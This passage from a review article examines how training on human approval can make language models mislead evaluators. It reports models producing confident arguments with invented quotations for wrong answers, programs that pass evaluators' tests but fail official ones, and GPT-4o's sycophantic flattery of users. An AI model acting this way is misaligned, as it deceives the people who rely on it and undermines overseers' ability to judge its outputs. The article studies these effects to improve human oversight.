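- For one reading model, the reward predicted the verdicts of people who had judged similar answers and arguments in an earlier study, with no time limit.
- For the other reading model, the reward predicted the votes of Chatbot Arena users.
- For the programming model, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest official tests for the problem.

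The evaluators had not supplied the judgements behind either reward for the reading task, so they were in effect fresh raters for the models trained on those rewards. This is less true of the programming task, because Wen and colleagues designed its reward to imitate how their evaluators had tested programs in a pilot study. Those evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

### What the evaluators accepted

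The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts as correct. Wen and colleagues measured this rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

| | Reading, reward from earlier judges | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
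| Incorrect judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' accuracy barely changed. With the first reading reward, evaluators were wrong more often after the model's training than if they had tossed a coin, even though mistakes reduced their pay. At their error rates, they would have earned an average of $2.36 per judgement before training and $2.12 after, compared with $2.25 for tossing a coin.

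Carelessness does not explain the increase either. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests. The result also did not come from a few gullible people, since between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

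The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic figures. An evaluator accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

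On one programming problem, the model's program from before training passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Its program from after training passed 26.8 per cent of the official tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The later program was also harder to read, so the evaluator had to rely on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, given for choosing the right answer or passing all the official tests. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, evaluators were unsure more often, because the model had not been rewarded for arguing convincingly. This supports the view that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning doesn't always make wrong answers more persuasive.

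The bonus did not prevent the increase, but we cannot tell whether it reduced the number of mistakes, because the experiment has no group of evaluators with flat pay.

### A model that could not see the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article on the 2026 blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the training itself. They examined the original code and found two problems with the reading task.

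The first problem was that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, around a tenth of the average story's length, before giving it to the model. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. The second was that neither of the reading reward models was given the story. They scored only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

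A model trained this way can learn to argue well for a guess but not to find the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, about 98 per cent of the model's answers were the same letter, either A or B.

They then corrected the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model that could take in a whole story, had it reason before answering, and gave the story to the reward model as well. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50 per cent. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story caused most of the improvement.

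The programming task had similar but less severe faults. The code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, unreadable style that confused the evaluators.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They also did not repeat the human study. Their corrected model was still wrong 28 per cent of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were.

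A rough calculation shows why both the false positive rate and the share of wrong answers matter. Suppose training had raised the false positive rate from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as in the original experiment, while the share of wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 per cent. Evaluators would have accepted a wrong answer in 23.8 per cent of all cases before training and 19.7 per cent after it. The model would have misled them less often overall, but they would have found each remaining mistake harder to catch.

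### The authors' reply

The original authors answered that they had built the flaws into the reward on purpose. Real raters cannot check every answer against a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model that cannot see the article stands in for them. They also pointed out that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so.

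The reply is reasonable for the reward model. A rater who has three minutes and a passage that takes 15 minutes to read must judge much of the argument on how it sounds, like a regulator who lacks the resources to check a firm's report. The reply is less convincing for the model in training, because raters' lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model, and a developer would normally want the model to have the information it needs. The original paper also described its setup as standard practice and did not mention the missing text.

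Neither side disputes that the human evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they had been screened, had no stake in the model, and lost money when they were wrong. Paying them for accuracy did not protect them from a model that had learned to argue but had no way to learn the truth. It is unknown how large the effect would be under ordinary training, where a model can often earn approval by being right.

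### Users who approved of flattery

Chandna and colleagues write that training on human approval has already produced misleading models in commercial products, but they attribute this to feedback from users, which they distinguish from the feedback of paid annotators. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

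According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had earlier blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

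OpenAI called this an early assessment. The company had introduced several changes at once, including better use of memory and fresher data, and did not publish a test that separated their effects. It also did not explain what made up the main reward signal, so the episode does not prove that paid raters had been restraining the model.

User feedback misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the update. In a trial, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company's standard behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of users' positive feedback, and later called this the wrong decision.

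The users had no career at OpenAI to protect, while the testers worked there. If career incentives were the main danger, we would expect the users to be the better judges. But a user who presses thumbs-up on an answer about their own plans or grievances has a personal reason to enjoy agreement, suffers no immediate loss if the answer is wrong, and has nobody checking the rating. Paid raters are better placed on all three counts, but the evaluators in the reading task show that this is not always enough to make them good judges.

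### Raising the price of a mistake

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google DeepMind, tested the effect of accuracy pay by comparing raters who were offered it with raters who weren't. Raters recruited through Prolific checked individual sentences from Gemini's answers. They could search the web, and some also saw material from an AI fact-checker. The bonus groups received an extra hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80 per cent of them right.

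On the 280 sentences that the fact-checker was least sure about, raters without AI help were right on 67.3 per cent with no bonus and 68.9 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus did not improve overall accuracy for raters with AI help either. It did make raters work more slowly, so they seem to have tried harder.

Raters may have thought the bonus was out of reach. They completed about 14 sentences an hour in these experiments, and a rater who was right 67 per cent of the time would have only about an 11 per cent chance of getting at least 80 per cent of 14 sentences right.

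The bonus may help raters with difficult material. On sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, which also tended to be harder for people, it raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent. This difference was only just statistically significant, and it was one of many comparisons. The bonus did not stop raters from trusting a wrong verdict. Those who could see the fact-checker's mistaken verdict and its reasoning still did worse than unassisted raters, even with the bonus.

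Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found a clearer benefit. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model would almost always get wrong, then let some participants ask the model for advice. In the groups with money at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

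| Second experiment, 812 people | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, without AI | 28% | 33% |
| Correct, with AI available | 10% | 17% |
| Declined to answer, without AI | 17% | 21% |
| Declined to answer, with AI available | 1% | 2% |

Money made people ask the AI less often and raised their accuracy, but people with access to the AI still did much worse than those without it. They were also more confident. With money at stake, their confidence averaged 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for people without access. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an answer does on a rater's screen. Money doubled accuracy in that experiment, but only from 7 to 14 per cent.

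These participants had to produce an answer rather than judge one, and the advice was wrong far more often than a commercial model's usually is, so the results are a better guide to how pay changes behaviour than to raters' errors. Marcoccia and colleagues also summarize experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted a mistaken AI became less accurate but more confident. Neither paying for accuracy nor adding time pressure eliminated this pattern.

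How a payment scheme treats doubt may matter as much as the size of the bonus. In the film experiments, participants could avoid any loss by admitting that they didn't know. When reminders before each question made the stakes more noticeable, people with AI access declined 8 per cent of questions, up from 2 per cent. Wen and colleagues' programmers had the opposite incentive. An evaluator who thought a program was equally likely to be right or wrong would have earned $5 on average by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming 75 per cent confidence, and $2 by admitting to being unsure. The scheme was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain why mistakes increased, but it may have made evaluators more willing to approve both versions.

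*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites earlier research in which workers judged more accurately when they were paid and also prompted to consider how their peers would respond than when they were only paid. Such a prompt could help with individual lapses, but it would do little for a rater whose peers would all make the same mistake.

### Explanations, evidence and practice

Raters often see an answer together with reasons for believing it, and those reasons can mislead them even when they are paid to be accurate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement about eight AI answers. The AI was right half the time. Participants judged more of its answers correct when they could read its reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards.

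*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions also helped readers catch mistakes in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but they became rarer after RLHF, so training can take this clue away.

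Jain and colleagues found a similar difference between evidence and argument. Showing raters only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 67.3 to 73.3 per cent, far more than the bonus did. This evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the fact-checker was right, but made raters less accurate when it was wrong.

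Raters' unassisted accuracy on the difficult sentences also rose with practice, from 67.3 per cent to 74.1 per cent later in the project, when raters from the same pool had done more fact-checking. The improvement might come partly from less able raters leaving, since the researchers did not assign practice at random. A confident verdict could still mislead the more practised raters. When they saw the fact-checker's full output, including how confident it was, their accuracy on these sentences fell to 70.0 per cent.

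The effects of expertise and time in RLHF are less certain. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability or vary the time limit, and they list both as questions for further research. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the bonus led people to spend more time but did not make them noticeably more accurate overall. However, those people were checking single sentences at their own pace. Someone who has three minutes for a 15-minute passage might benefit much more from extra time.

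In some settings, people are more receptive to right answers than to wrong ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment on supervising AI systems, measured how far people's beliefs moved toward a language model's answer after they talked to it. On average, the odds they gave the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Their accuracy improved from about 56 to 69 per cent, though the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Talking to a mostly accurate model can therefore improve people's judgement on average while still drawing them toward its errors.

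### An assistant with a record

A rater may judge the same model for weeks, which gives them a chance to learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, making it always right or always wrong on the first four. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not.

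In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent. The assistant always argued that they were wrong. The table shows how many of the roughly 200 students in these conversations gave up the correct answer.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
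| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students did not become warier of an assistant that had misled them four times. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance. An earlier experiment without feedback used questions that students were unsure about, and the assistant persuaded about 90 per cent of the students regardless of its record. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people had evidence of mistakes.

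Prior knowledge gave some protection. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that an assistant would persuade 82 per cent of people who were right but 50 per cent confident, and 60 per cent of those who were right and 90 per cent confident. This suggests that experts would resist wrong answers better within their own field, although confidence is only a rough measure of expertise. The studies did not compare different levels of pay for accuracy.

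Giving reasons also made the assistants more persuasive. In the third experiment, assistants that could hold a conversation persuaded 42 per cent of participants on the last question, while a single line stating the supposed correct answer persuaded 17 per cent. The situation of a rater who reads a finished answer with an argument is somewhere between the two. The assistants were instructed to persuade, so the results show how a fluent model can affect people's judgement, not what RLHF would teach it to do.

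The 67 per cent in the table is the most worrying figure for raters. Feedback protected students from an assistant that was always wrong, but students who had learned that an assistant was reliable were more likely to follow it when it was wrong than students who had received no feedback. Commercial models are usually right about easy questions. A developer that shows raters the correct answers to gold questions the model also gets right may teach them to trust the model on harder questions that it gets wrong. Including gold questions that the model gets wrong would give raters a reason to check its answers.
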